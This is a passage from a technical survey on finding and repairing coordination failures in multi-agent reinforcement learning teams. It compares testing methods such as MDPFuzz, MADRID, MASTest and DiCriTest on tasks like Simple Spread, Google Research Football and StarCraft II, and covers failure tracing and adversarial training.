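Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote MDPFuzz and tested it on seven tasks, including Simple Spread, with 5,000 runs per method. A simpler version without the novelty calculation found at least as many failures as full MDPFuzz in every task, and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. In all but one task, full MDPFuzz spent more time calculating novelty than running the agents. Both versions found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks.

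The failures in Simple Spread were less varied, however. In Mazouni and colleagues' plots, failures from random testing were widely spread, while those from both versions of MDPFuzz concentrated in particular clusters. The plots reduce 12 coordinates to two, so they are only suggestive, but some of these clusters contained few failures from random testing, so each approach found failures that the other mostly missed.

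### When low rewards don't lead to failures

MDPFuzz and the genetic algorithm both use low rewards to guide the search. This works if starts near a failure also have lower rewards than safe ones. Lin and colleagues found that it often isn't true of well-trained agents. They tested four single agents that failed in only 0.06% to 0.23% of random runs, and counted how many tests each method needed to find a first failure:

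| Task | Random | MDPFuzz | Quality-diversity search | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 492 | 2,341 | 1,617 | 63 |
| Land a spacecraft | 533 | 616 | 567 | 70 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 2,177 | 96 | 656 | 444 |
| Make a humanoid robot walk | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,789 | 525 |

In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500, so the reward can't show which successes were close to failure. In the landing task, rewards varied, but some safe starts near the centre had low rewards and could draw the search away from the failures. Reward guidance worked well in the hill task because low-reward starts surrounded the failures.

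PRT, the researchers' own method, ignores rewards. The tester specifies which starting values look hardest, such as a high initial speed, and PRT gives these values priority. It places new tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones. Its success depends on the tester's guess. In the hill task, the failures were some distance from where Lin and colleagues expected them, and MDPFuzz found one with far fewer tests than PRT did. For Simple Spread, Lin and colleagues suggest starting the agents close together but didn't test this.

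The comparison is somewhat uneven. MDPFuzz started with 2,000 successful runs that did not count towards its total, and in the humanoid task it ran without its novelty calculation, which would have taken about nine minutes per test. The results also cover only the first failure, so they don't show which method would find the most kinds.

In Simple Spread, a team may get a low return only because the landmarks were far away. The gap between its return and that of a better policy from the same start estimates the team's regret. For example, if one team scores −60 and −25 from two starts, and a second team scores −58 and 0 from the same starts, the gaps are 2 and 25. The second start therefore reveals the more serious weakness in the first team, even though its return is higher there.

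### Keeping the worst case in every category

Regret can still lead a search to the same failure repeatedly. Quality-diversity search prevents one failure from taking over the results by dividing possible solutions into categories and keeping the best one in each. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced a simple version called MAP-Elites:

1. Choose a few features and divide their possible values into a grid. This grid is called the archive.
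2. Create some random solutions, score them and put each in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a solution from the archive and change it at random.
4. Score the new solution and find its cell.
5. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there. Return to step 3.

When testers use MAP-Elites, each solution is a test case and a higher score means a worse failure. Suppose a tester of Simple Spread divides starts into cells by the distance between the agents. One cell holds a start with a regret of 20, and the next holds one with a regret of 5. A new start with a regret of 12 would not replace the first of these if it fell in the same cell, but it would replace the second. An ordinary search for the highest regret might discard the new start in either case, because 12 is less than 20.

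A solution from one cell can also lead to a better solution in another. If a small change to the starting state with a regret of 20 moves the agents slightly further apart, the new state may belong in the next cell and still expose a serious failure. The main drawback is the number of runs, since MAP-Elites needs many evaluations to fill its grid, as Mouret points out.

### How MADRID tests a football team

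In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) combined MAP-Elites with regret in a method called MADRID. They used it to test TiZero, a team that plays the full eleven-a-side game in Google Research Football.

Each test case, or level, consists of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the ball and 20 outfield players. The goalkeepers always start near their own goals, and the game's built-in AI controls them. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups levels by the cell the ball is in, so the levels cover situations from defence to attack on both sides of the pitch.

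The archive also has an axis for the 51 reference policies used to calculate regret. Of these, 48 are versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the other three are the game's easy, medium and hard built-in teams. The full archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 places.

MADRID starts with random levels for each reference policy. It then repeatedly picks a level and its reference policy, adds Gaussian noise to the positions of the players and the ball, and estimates the regret of the new level. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pitch where starting positions span 1.8 units lengthwise and 0.8 units across. The experiments used CMA-ME, a version of MAP-Elites that adapts its random changes based on which earlier ones worked.

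The regret formula is

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores first, −1 if B scores first and 0 if neither scores. The first term is the cross-play value, where the reference policy plays against TiZero. The second is the self-play value, where TiZero replaces the reference policy and plays against itself. A run ends with the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. Because the game is partly random, MADRID averages the result over four repetitions.

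Suppose the reference policy scores in all four cross-play runs. In self-play, the side that replaces it concedes in three runs, and neither side scores in the fourth. Then

cross-play value = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1

self-play value = (−1 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = −0.75

regret = 1 − (−0.75) = 1.75.

Samvelyan and colleagues found a level with this regret, although other scores can also produce it. The highest possible regret is 2. A regret of 1 can mean either that the reference policy scores where TiZero doesn't, or that TiZero concedes from a position where the reference policy does not.

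### Weaknesses in TiZero

TiZero seemed a strong team. According to *TiZero* (2023), the team trained for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two A100 GPUs. Its players averaged 19.2 passes, compared with 5.3 for WeKick, which won a 2020 competition with over 1,000 entries.

MADRID found levels with high regret all over the pitch. In about 90% of the levels it found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. Across all reference policies, the reference side scored against TiZero in about 70% of runs, and most of the other runs had no goals. As reference policies, later saved versions of TiZero exposed larger weaknesses than earlier ones did, and the built-in teams exposed about as much as versions from the middle of training.

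The 90% figure comes from levels that MADRID selected for high regret, so it isn't an estimate of how often weaker teams outplay TiZero in normal matches. On random levels, the average regret was slightly below zero, which means TiZero was usually the better team.

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the levels with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of mistake:

- Players passed to teammates who were clearly offside.
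- They shot into their own goal without being under pressure.
- They always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one level, a slow-moving attacker walked past three defenders and scored.
- They shot from narrow angles.
- They shot while sprinting, which made them miss easy chances.
- They hesitated before shooting, which gave opponents time to take the ball.
- They kept the ball when a teammate was better placed to score.
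- The player with the ball ran back and forth without purpose.
- Defenders left space for an attacker to shoot.
- The whole team ran back towards its own goal while the ball was near the opponents' goal, leaving one attacker without support.
- An attacker ignored a ball that it could have reached before the goalkeeper.

Offside passes, missed passes and the team's retreat involve several players' decisions, but shooting from a narrow angle or while sprinting looks more like an individual mistake. MADRID's score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure, so a person has to watch the runs to tell them apart.

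#### Did the search help?

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods. The random baseline drew new levels and kept no archive. The targeted baseline kept the worst level in each cell but drew each new level from scratch instead of changing one it had found. This baseline did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind.

The targeted baseline is a fairer comparison than random levels because, like MADRID, it keeps the worst result in every cell. This explains part of MADRID's advantage over random levels. MADRID's lead over the targeted baseline must therefore come from reusing earlier levels as starting points.

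Keeping the level with the highest estimated regret also favours lucky results. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy each score a goal half the time from some level and never concede, so the true regret is zero. With four repetitions each, the estimate is still 0.75 or more about 3.5% of the time. If 30 such levels fall into the same cell, the chance that at least one gets an estimate that high is about 66%. The published algorithm doesn't rerun stored levels, so a lucky estimate stays until a higher one replaces it. A tester can correct this by repeating the final levels many more times.

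The search also took a lot of computation. Samvelyan and colleagues used three random seeds for each of the 51 reference policies, and a run took about 8.5 days on one V100 GPU and 10 CPUs. If each pairing of a seed and a policy was a separate run, testing took about 1,300 GPU-days and 13,000 CPU-days. Training TiZero took only about 90 GPU-days, although on a newer GPU model, but it took more CPU time, about 36,000 CPU-days.

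#### Is TiZero still a leading team?

TiZero was still among the leading football systems in early 2025. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) calls it state of the art, with a win rate of about 95% against strong opponents, and also calls Fictitious Cross-Play state of the art, with a win rate above 94%. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists both among systems for the full game. The win rates don't come from matches between the two, so they don't show which is better. MADRID's results apply only to TiZero, and another team might have different weaknesses.

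### Limits of the reference policies and the grid

The true regret compares the tested team with the best possible policy, π\*, which nobody has. Since no reference policy can do better than π\*,

V(π\*, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero) ≥ V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the true regret if the tester knows the average results exactly. A high value means that a better result was possible, but a value of zero means only that this reference policy did no better, perhaps because it has the same weakness as the policy being tested. Shared weaknesses are a particular concern with MADRID because 48 of its 51 reference policies come from TiZero's own training.

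Kang and colleagues used a similar comparison to exclude starts from which no policy could succeed. They counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. This also hides any real weakness that both policies share.

The choice of grid also limits which failures the tester finds. For each reference policy, MADRID keeps only the level with the highest regret in each cell. If the ball starts in the same cell in two levels, and one leads to an own goal and the other to an offside pass, one of those failures is dropped. The same mistake can also fill many cells, for example if TiZero always shoots while sprinting. The archive has 8,160 places, but Samvelyan and colleagues described 11 kinds of mistake.

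A tester who cares about coordination could instead build a grid from measures of the team's behaviour, such as the number of passes and the distance between players. A grid over all 42 coordinates would be impractical, because dividing each into just two ranges would create about 4.4 trillion cells. Kang and colleagues also warn that features chosen by hand for one task may not suit another.

The levels may also be unrealistic. MADRID can put any outfield player almost anywhere on the pitch, including in positions that rarely or never arise in a match. If a reference policy scores from such a position, TiZero could have played better there, but this doesn't show that the weakness matters in normal play.

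Football is competitive as well as cooperative. In cross-play, TiZero controls the opposing side, so a high regret can mean that TiZero attacks or defends badly against the reference policy. The slow-moving attacker exposed a defensive weakness. TiZero's attackers always sprint, so self-play would never have produced that opponent.

In a purely cooperative task there is no opponent, so regret is the reference team's return minus the tested team's return from the same start. The tester should replace the whole team for this comparison. If the tester replaces only one agent, its conventions could clash with those of its teammates, as in cross-play between separately trained partners. The mixed team might then do badly, and the estimated regret could be low even where the original team had a serious weakness.

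## Combining varied exploration with pressure at critical states

A tester with 1,000 episodes has to divide them between exploration, which means running the team in unfamiliar situations to find new behaviour, and exploitation, which means putting pressure on a known weak point.

Suppose a team has ten weaknesses, and the tester knows one of them. Tests aimed at the known weakness fail 20% of the time. A random test has a 0.1% chance of exposing each of the ten, so it fails 1% of the time. The average results would be:

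| Tests of the known weakness | Random tests | Failures | Weaknesses found, including the known one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 105 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 6.7 |

Exploration finds more weaknesses, but most of them appear only once or twice, which may be too few examples to work out the cause. It also gives diminishing returns, as the first 500 random tests find about 3.5 new weaknesses and the next 500 find about two more. A real tester doesn't know these rates in advance, so the methods below have to estimate where further tests will be useful.

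### Treating variety as a second goal

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added variety to Indago, the tool that predicts which starting states will make a single agent fail. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, scores each candidate start on its predicted probability of failure and its distance from the starts already chosen. It looks for candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores.

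Suppose three such candidates have failure probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, and distances of 1, 6 and 7. Moving from the first candidate to the second lowers the probability by only 0.05 and increases the distance by 5. Moving from the second to the third lowers the probability by another 0.45 and increases the distance by only 1. The second candidate is therefore the "knee point", the best compromise between the two goals.

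INDAGO-Nexus found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in tests with a simulated car and up to 40% more in a parking task. Choosing the knee point usually worked better than choosing the candidate most likely to fail. The search looked for variety only in the starting conditions, but Bartlett and colleagues counted distinct failures by grouping the recorded runs. Varied starts therefore led to varied behaviour in these tasks, unlike in the earlier test with a two-legged robot.

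### How MASTest tests a team

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this combination to teams in *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation*. They argued that attacks on teams search for failures without regard to how varied those failures are, and that single-agent methods don't transfer directly to teams. Their method, MASTest, searches for varied behaviour and adaptively perturbs agents' actions at critical states to cause more failures and more kinds of failure.

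Gross and colleagues describe MASTest as combining several measures to build its set of test cases. These include the diversity of individual agents, the diversity of the team, the degree of failures (whether a defeat is narrow or total), and their frequency.

MASTest calculates the diversity measures from abstract versions of the states and trajectories, which ignore small differences so that nearly identical runs count as the same. One simple way to do this in Simple Spread would be to divide the square into cells and record only which cells each agent passes through. If the square is 2 units wide and the cells are 0.5 units wide, each agent can be in any of 16 cells, which gives 256 combinations for two agents. With cells 0.1 units wide, there are 160,000 combinations, and almost every run looks new. If the cells are too large, a collision and a near miss may look identical.

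Perturbing actions only at critical states leaves more of the test budget for exploration. Suppose two agents have five actions each and an episode lasts 25 steps. If each run replaces one agent's action at one step, testing every alternative takes 25 × 2 × 4 = 200 runs, plus one undisturbed run for comparison. A budget of 1,000 runs would cover four starting states. If only three of the steps are critical, each starting state needs 3 × 2 × 4 + 1 = 25 runs, and the same budget covers 40. The saving depends on identifying the critical steps correctly, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

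### Why individual and team diversity differ

A team can repeat a mistake even when every agent follows a new path, or make a new mistake when every path is familiar. The following four runs of Simple Spread, with landmarks at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), illustrate both cases.

| Run | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes to the left landmark | Goes to the left landmark | Both cover one landmark |
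| B | Goes to the right landmark | Goes to the right landmark | Both cover one landmark |
| C | Crosses from upper left to the right landmark | Crosses from upper right to the left landmark at the same time | They collide where their paths cross |
| D | Takes the same path as in C | Takes the same path as in C, but sets off later | No collision, but one landmark stays uncovered for longer |

Each agent finishes run A 1 unit from where it finishes run B, so the runs would score as very different on a measure of individual paths. But in both runs the agents finish with zero distance between them, and the team has made the same mistake. A search guided only by individual diversity could fill its collection with variations of this failure.

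In runs C and D, each agent passes through the same places in the same order. If the abstraction ignores how long an agent stays in each place, individual diversity is zero. But the agents meet only in C, so measuring the distance between them over time would distinguish the collision in C from the delay in D.

Team diversity alone isn't enough either. Runs A and B might have different causes, such as one agent's bias towards the left and the other's towards the right. A tester who kept only one run could fix one bias and miss the other.

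### What MASTest's percentages mean

Ma and colleagues tested MASTest on cooperative navigation (Simple Spread) and StarCraft II, both with cooperating teams. They report these increases over the baseline methods:

| Measure | Cooperative navigation | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between failures | 29.55% to 103.57% | 74.07% to 370.00% |
| Number of failure patterns | 71.44% to 300.00% | 50% to 500% |

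A failure pattern is a group of similar failures, so the lower row is closer to what a tester wants to know. A 500% increase means six times as many patterns, which could be 6 instead of 1 or 60 instead of 10. The percentage is less reliable when the counts are small. If the baseline had found one more pattern, the increase would have been 200% in the first case and 445% in the second.

The published percentages could come from small counts of patterns. For StarCraft II, the smallest whole numbers that match are 6 for MASTest, 4 for the best baseline and 1 for the worst. For cooperative navigation, they are 12, 7 and 3, apart from a small rounding difference. The real counts may differ, since any multiple of these numbers would give the same percentages, and averages over repeated tests need not be whole numbers.

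The distances are harder to interpret. An increase of 370% could be from 0.10 to 0.47 or from 10 to 47, and whether either is large depends on the scale of the game. The average distance can also be high when a method finds very few kinds of failure. Suppose one method finds 100 failures, half at position 0 on a line and half at position 10. Their average distance is about 5.1. Another method finds 100 failures spread equally over positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It has found five kinds of failure instead of two, but their average distance is only about 1.6.

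MASTest improved both measures in both environments, which is stronger evidence than an improvement in either measure alone. To get the extra variety, however, MASTest has to run episodes and analyse the trajectories before it can assess a test case, which DisQ does not. Gross and colleagues did not include MASTest in their experiments, so it's unclear which method would find more kinds of failure in the same computing time.

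### How DiCriTest switches between modes

Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *DiCriTest*, use an explicit rule to decide when to explore. Their method works with two descriptions of a test. One is its scenario, the starting values that the tester controls. The other is the agents' behaviour during the run. The search goes as follows:

1. Divide the range of each starting value into intervals, so that the possible starts form a grid of cells. For each cell, record the number of tests and the share that failed.
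2. Calculate the share of the last W tests that failed.
3. If this share is above a threshold θ, choose a start where small changes have a large effect on the score, and change it slightly. Chu and colleagues call this local perturbation.
4. If the share is below θ, choose a start from an untested cell. With probability α, this cell has to be next to one with a high share of failures. This is global exploration.
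5. Run the agents. If they don't fail, save the start for later use if it scored worse than the start it came from or if the behaviour was unusual. Return to step 2.

For cooperative navigation, W is 1,000 and θ is 0.13, so the search explores globally when fewer than 130 of the last 1,000 tests failed. If 200 of the last 1,000 tests failed, spread evenly, and the current area then stops producing failures, a search with a fixed window size needs about 350 more tests before it switches to exploring globally.

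The problem is more serious if the area keeps producing failures. The rule counts every failure in full, even if it is nearly identical to the previous one. If 20% of local tests expose the same weakness, the share stays above 13% and the rule keeps the search there. Saving starting points with unusual behaviour makes the local tests more varied, but it doesn't change the switching rule.

Searching the cells next to known failures also becomes less practical as the number of starting values grows. With N values, a cell can have up to 3ᴺ − 1 neighbours, counting diagonal ones. Two values give up to 8 neighbours, and the eight values in the example with two agents and two landmarks give up to 6,560. Testing all 6,560 once would use most of the 10,000 tests that Chu and colleagues allowed for cooperative navigation.

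#### More failures, but less variety than random testing

Chu and colleagues tested five systems: an aircraft collision-avoidance network, a two-legged robot, two driving agents and a cooperative navigation team. Only the last is a cooperating team. Its results show the trade-off clearly:

| Measure | Random testing | MDPFuzz | DiCriTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, with random testing set to 100 | 100 | 163 | 214 |
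| Cells covered | 783 | 473 | 645 |
| Average similarity of behaviour (lower is more varied) | 0.000049 | 0.0107 | 0.000059 |

DiCriTest found about twice as many failures as random testing but covered fewer cells. It did better than MDPFuzz on all three measures. The coverage comparison partly favours DiCriTest by design, since the formula counts every tested cell and global exploration deliberately chooses untested ones. The similarity figures are also uncertain, because Chu and colleagues write that DiCriTest reduced similarity by 19.3% compared with MDPFuzz, but the values in their table imply a reduction of more than 99%.

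DiCriTest found an average of 56.23% more failures than MDPFuzz across the five systems, but much of that average comes from a 183.33% gain on one of the driving agents. The average gain on the other four systems is 24.46%. In the journal version, *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report a higher average gain of 71.37%.

The coverage results again show why percentages should be read alongside absolute counts. With the same driving agent, coverage rose by 367%, from 9 cells to 42. In cooperative navigation it rose by only 36%, from 473 cells to 645, but this added 172 cells, compared with 33 in the driving test. Although the driving test covered more cells than before, the agent's behaviour became less varied, with a similarity score about 4,000 times as high as under MDPFuzz. Chu and colleagues explain that similar failures occurred in different cells.

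#### How much should exploration follow known failures?

The setting α controls how often global exploration stays close to known failures. Chu and colleagues varied it in the aircraft task, using 100,000 tests for each value:

| α | Failures | Cells covered | Average distance between failing starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 752 | 98 | 6,776 |
| 0.2 | 585 | 113 | 7,343 |
| 0.4 | 636 | 111 | 7,530 |
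| 0.6 | 718 | 130 | 6,702 |
| 0.8 | 973 | 135 | 6,211 |
| 1 | 820 | 150 | 6,370 |

They recommend α = 0.8, which had the highest combined score for the number and variety of failures. They say that a higher α produces more failures but less variety. The distances mostly fit this, but the coverage doesn't, since the search covered the fewest cells with α = 0 and the most with α = 1. The number of failures doesn't rise steadily with α either.

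Some of these differences may be due to chance. In this task, W is 1,000 and θ is 0.001, so the search explores globally only if none of the last 1,000 tests failed. Every version averaged between about 6 and 10 failures per 1,000 tests. Unless the failures came in bursts, the search would almost never have used global exploration, the only mode in which α has an effect.

### Varied opponents for competitive agents

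Ma's group also developed AdvTest, a method for testing agents that play against an opponent. *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method trains adversaries to defeat the tested agent in different ways. AdvTest adds constraints during the adversary's training, which requires choosing suitable constraints, when to introduce them and which one to add next.

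For example, if an adversary always wins by attacking early, a constraint might penalise early attacks. The adversary would then have to find another way to win, perhaps by drawing its opponent out of position. Each new strategy could expose a different weakness. On four StarCraft II maps, AdvTest exposed more diverse failures than the baseline methods.

AdvTest tests how well an agent copes with changing opponents, so its results don't show how well teammates coordinate. If a tester used the same approach on a team, an adversary might win by separating the teammates or by exploiting one unit's poor aim, and the tester would have to examine the runs to find out which.

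### Is a forced failure the team's fault?

In AdvTest the tested agent chooses its own actions throughout, and DiCriTest changes only the starting scenario. MASTest changes actions during the run, so those changes may partly cause a failure.

Gross and colleagues define coordination failure in a way that excludes the forced mistake itself, because the agent didn't choose it. They also distinguish tests that perturb agents, which they associate with security threats, from tests of how unperturbed agents cooperate. On this view, a tester who makes a car accelerate into a junction and records the crash learns nothing about the car's decisions.

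However, the team chooses its own actions again after the perturbation ends. If a second car has time to brake but doesn't, its policy has a weakness that could also matter when a real car malfunctions. The importance of a failure therefore depends on how much of the loss the team could still have prevented.

A tester can estimate this by measuring regret from the state just after the forced action. Suppose the tested team would normally earn 20 from this point in the episode, but earns 8 after one forced action. A reference team earns 17 after the same action. If these averages are accurate, the loss of 12 divides into

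20 − 8 = (20 − 17) + (17 − 8) = 3 + 9.

The tested team could have avoided at least 9 of the loss of 12 by responding better, so the forced action made at most 3 unavoidable.

A large loss can also reflect how much the team depends on one agent. EMAI, a method by Chen and colleagues, measures importance with random actions. It would rate a StarCraft team's only healer as important if the team lost whenever the healer acted at random, even if the healer's normal decisions were all correct. Chen and colleagues note, though, that an excessively high contribution from one agent may indicate a lack of cooperation. The fault would then be in how the team divides its work, and correcting the healer's policy would not remove it.

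A failure that follows a forced action is more clearly the team's own if the same situation can arise without one. A tester can search undisturbed runs for states that match the one the perturbation produced, using the same kind of abstraction that groups similar runs. If the team sometimes reaches that state without a perturbation and then fails, the perturbation only found an existing weakness sooner. If no undisturbed run reaches it, the failure is still useful evidence about faulty equipment, but the tester shouldn't count it as a failure in normal operation.

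## Tracing a failure to its source and repairing the team

To repair a team, a developer has to know where the failure began. The agent that looks faulty first may only be reacting to a teammate's error. Suppose one car in a convoy brakes slightly late, the next brakes harder to keep its distance, and the third swerves off the road. A monitor that detects unusual driving will flag the third car, but retraining only that car would not fix the first car's late braking.

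In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) developed a two-stage method for finding Patient-0, their term for the agent where a failure starts. The first stage finds the agent whose policy becomes unstable earliest. The second checks whether a teammate caused that instability. Both stages need access to the agents' networks.

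### Measuring each agent's instability

The first stage measures how abruptly an agent's preference for an action could change. Let a\* be the action that agent i prefers after observation oᵢ. Its cost is

Jᵢ(oᵢ) = −ln πᵢ(a\* | oᵢ),

which is close to zero when the agent almost always takes a\*. The tester adds a small change η to the observation, keeps a\* fixed and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction:

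Lᵢ = Jᵢ(oᵢ + η) − [Jᵢ(oᵢ) + ∇Jᵢ(oᵢ) · η].

This difference is the Taylor remainder. It reflects the curvature of the cost, which is high where a small change in the observation can alter the policy sharply.

Suppose η is 0.1 and an agent moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), where x is a number it observes. At x = 0.5, the agent moves right 99.3% of the time and the remainder is 0.0025. At x = 0.05, it moves right 62% of the time and the remainder is 0.105, about 43 times as large.

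The tester first records the range of each agent's remainders in runs without faults. In a failed run, the first agent whose remainder rises well above its own range is the suspected source of the failure.

A large remainder means the agent's choice could easily change, not that it has made a mistake. Shefin and colleagues caused failures by forcing one agent, the victim, to take bad actions. A forced action doesn't change the victim's network or what it observes at that moment, so the victim's remainder can stay low while its unexpected move puts a teammate in an unfamiliar situation.

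### Following the influence back

The second stage uses each agent's critic, Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which estimates agent i's future reward from the state and everyone's actions. The method treats −Qᵢ as a cost. It calculates the gradient g and the matrix of second derivatives H of this cost with respect to teammate j's action, then two numbers:

Gᵢⱼ = ‖g‖₂ and Dᵢⱼ = gᵀHg.

G measures how strongly a small change in agent j's action affects agent i's expected cost. As the change grows, the effect accelerates if D is positive and levels off if D is negative.

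The method then scores each teammate's contribution to agent i's instability:

I(j → i) = Σ ω(T − t) × 1[Dᵢⱼ(t) > 0] × |Lⱼ(t) − L̄ⱼ|.

The sum covers the steps up to T, when the first stage flagged agent i. L̄ⱼ is agent j's normal remainder, ω gives recent steps more weight, and the middle term is 1 when D is positive and 0 otherwise. The method then moves to the teammate with the highest score and repeats the calculation from there. It stops when the remaining scores are negligible or the next agent is already in the chain.

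Suppose the method has flagged agent 1, and the weights for the last three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Agent 3's remainders differed from normal by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05, but D was positive only in the first and last steps, so agent 3's score is 0.25 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.06. Agent 2's remainders differed by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, with D positive throughout, so agent 2's score is 0.05. The method moves to agent 3 because its score is higher.

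As published, this score uses only the sign of D, so a teammate with a very unstable policy counts in full even if its actions barely affect agent i. The method uses G later, when it draws a graph of how the failure spread. Each arrow shows the average influence, how often that influence was accelerating, and how long the failure took to reach the next agent.

In one run of Simple Spread with five agents, Shefin and colleagues attacked agent 3 from steps 5 to 8. Agent 1 crossed its threshold first, at step 7, while agent 3's remainder stayed fairly low. The second stage still correctly traced the failure to agent 3.

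### How often the method finds the source

Shefin and colleagues used 500 base episodes for each size of Simple Spread team and 100 for a StarCraft battle between three Stalkers and three Zealots. They trained the teams with MADDPG or HATRPO, a method that limits how far each update can change a policy. The third column of results covers only runs in which the first stage flagged a teammate before the true source:

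| Task and training | Correct after first stage | Wrongly flagged teammates corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
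| StarCraft, HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The first stage accounts for most of the accuracy. In the StarCraft test with MADDPG, correcting 70.8% of all first-stage errors would have raised the accuracy to 95.3%. It reached only 88.2%, probably because many errors were of another kind, such as flagging no agent, or because the second stage replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

The study does not compare its method with a competing one. A tester who logs both the action each network chose and the action the agent took could find a forced error immediately, so the method is more useful without such logs. The method also assumes that each failure has a single source. In the earlier example where both agents go to the left landmark, neither choice was wrong in itself, so any method that must name one agent will give a misleading answer.

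A second experiment tested whether the influence measures identify dangerous moments. Shefin and colleagues forced the same kind of wrong action at two moments in an episode, one with high G and positive D, the other with low G and no acceleration. In Simple Spread, the wrong action caused longer instability in a teammate at the first kind of moment in 71% to 82% of comparisons. In StarCraft, the figures were 55% and 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

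The team lost more reward at the supposedly dangerous moments in only 48% to 62% of comparisons. Shefin and colleagues take this as evidence that instability reveals weaknesses that don't show up in the reward. But it could also mean that the extra instability often did the team no extra harm.

The method also requires a critic that takes every agent's action as input. HATRPO doesn't have one, so the researchers trained one on recorded runs. The results depend on the chosen thresholds and time windows, and the second derivatives add computation.

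A tester can check whether a suspected agent contributed to a failure by reloading the state just before its first unusual action and replacing that action. If the team then succeeds, the action contributed to the failure. If replacing either of two agents' actions prevents the failure, the combination of the two actions caused it.

### Retraining on the failures

The most direct repair is to start more training episodes from the states where the team failed. If such a state comes up in one ordinary episode in 1,000, the agents meet it about ten times in 10,000 episodes. Starting a fifth of those episodes there gives them 2,000 attempts, while the other episodes help preserve their normal play. In Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues' agents coped better with new partners after training from more varied states, which gives this approach some support.

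Retraining a team can also turn one coordination failure into another. Suppose two agents learn separately, and each values going left at −0.2 and going right at −0.3. Both go left and receive a reward of −1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, each lowers its value for left to −0.6, so both prefer right. They then go right together, receive −1 and lower that value to −0.65, so both prefer left. They will keep switching together until random exploration or a difference in their observations leads them to choose differently.

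Retraining one agent while its teammate's policy stays fixed avoids this problem. But if the agents share one network, any change made for one applies to both.

Evidence from single robots suggests that recordings of failures may not be enough to repair a team. *LEAF* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies on runs labelled as successes or failures, then instructed the robots to succeed. It found limited learning from the failures, both on the training tasks and on versions with new random seeds. In the failures the researchers inspected, the robot deviated slightly, then tried and failed to recover. However, these robots learned by imitating recordings, whereas a team that retrains by reinforcement learning can try other actions from the failing state and see what happens.

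### Training against varied attackers

Recorded failures cover only the weaknesses a tester has already found. A developer can instead train an attacker alongside the team to keep searching for new weaknesses as the team improves. But the team may learn to beat that one attacker and remain vulnerable to others.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, designed ROMANCE to prevent this. Each attacker may override at most K actions per episode. It chooses a moment and a victim, and the victim then takes the action with its own lowest Q-value. The training works as follows:

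1. Select several attackers from an archive, with preference for those that lower the team's reward most.
2. Train them further while the team's policies stay fixed.
3. Add each new attacker to the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one there. Otherwise, keep one of the two at random. If the archive is too large, delete its oldest member.
4. Train the team against the selected attackers, then return to step 1.

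The archive keeps some earlier attackers available, so the team is less likely to forget how to deal with them. In step 2, the attackers minimise

(average attack loss) − α × JSD(v₁, …, vₙ),

where vⱼ contains attacker j's probabilities of choosing each victim or not attacking. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, measures how much the attackers' choices differ, and α sets the importance of variety. If two attackers choose between two victims with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the JSD is 0.19. If each always picks a different victim, it is 0.69, and if they behave identically, it is zero.

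Because every victim takes its lowest-valued action, the attackers differ only in which agents they attack and when. Training never includes other kinds of wrong action, such as one that looks safe to the victim but harms its teammates.

### Does the variety help?

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with four other kinds of training on six StarCraft maps. RARL trains one attacker alongside the team, while RAP trains several but doesn't reward them for being different. Averaged over the maps, the win rates were:

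| Training | No attack | Random attacks | New attackers generated by ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95.3% | 74.6% | 32.4% |
| Random attacks | 96.4% | 76.3% | 53.5% |
| RARL, one attacker | 87.4% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| RAP, several attackers | 93.7% | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| ROMANCE, varied attackers | 96.2% | 83.4% | 83.1% |

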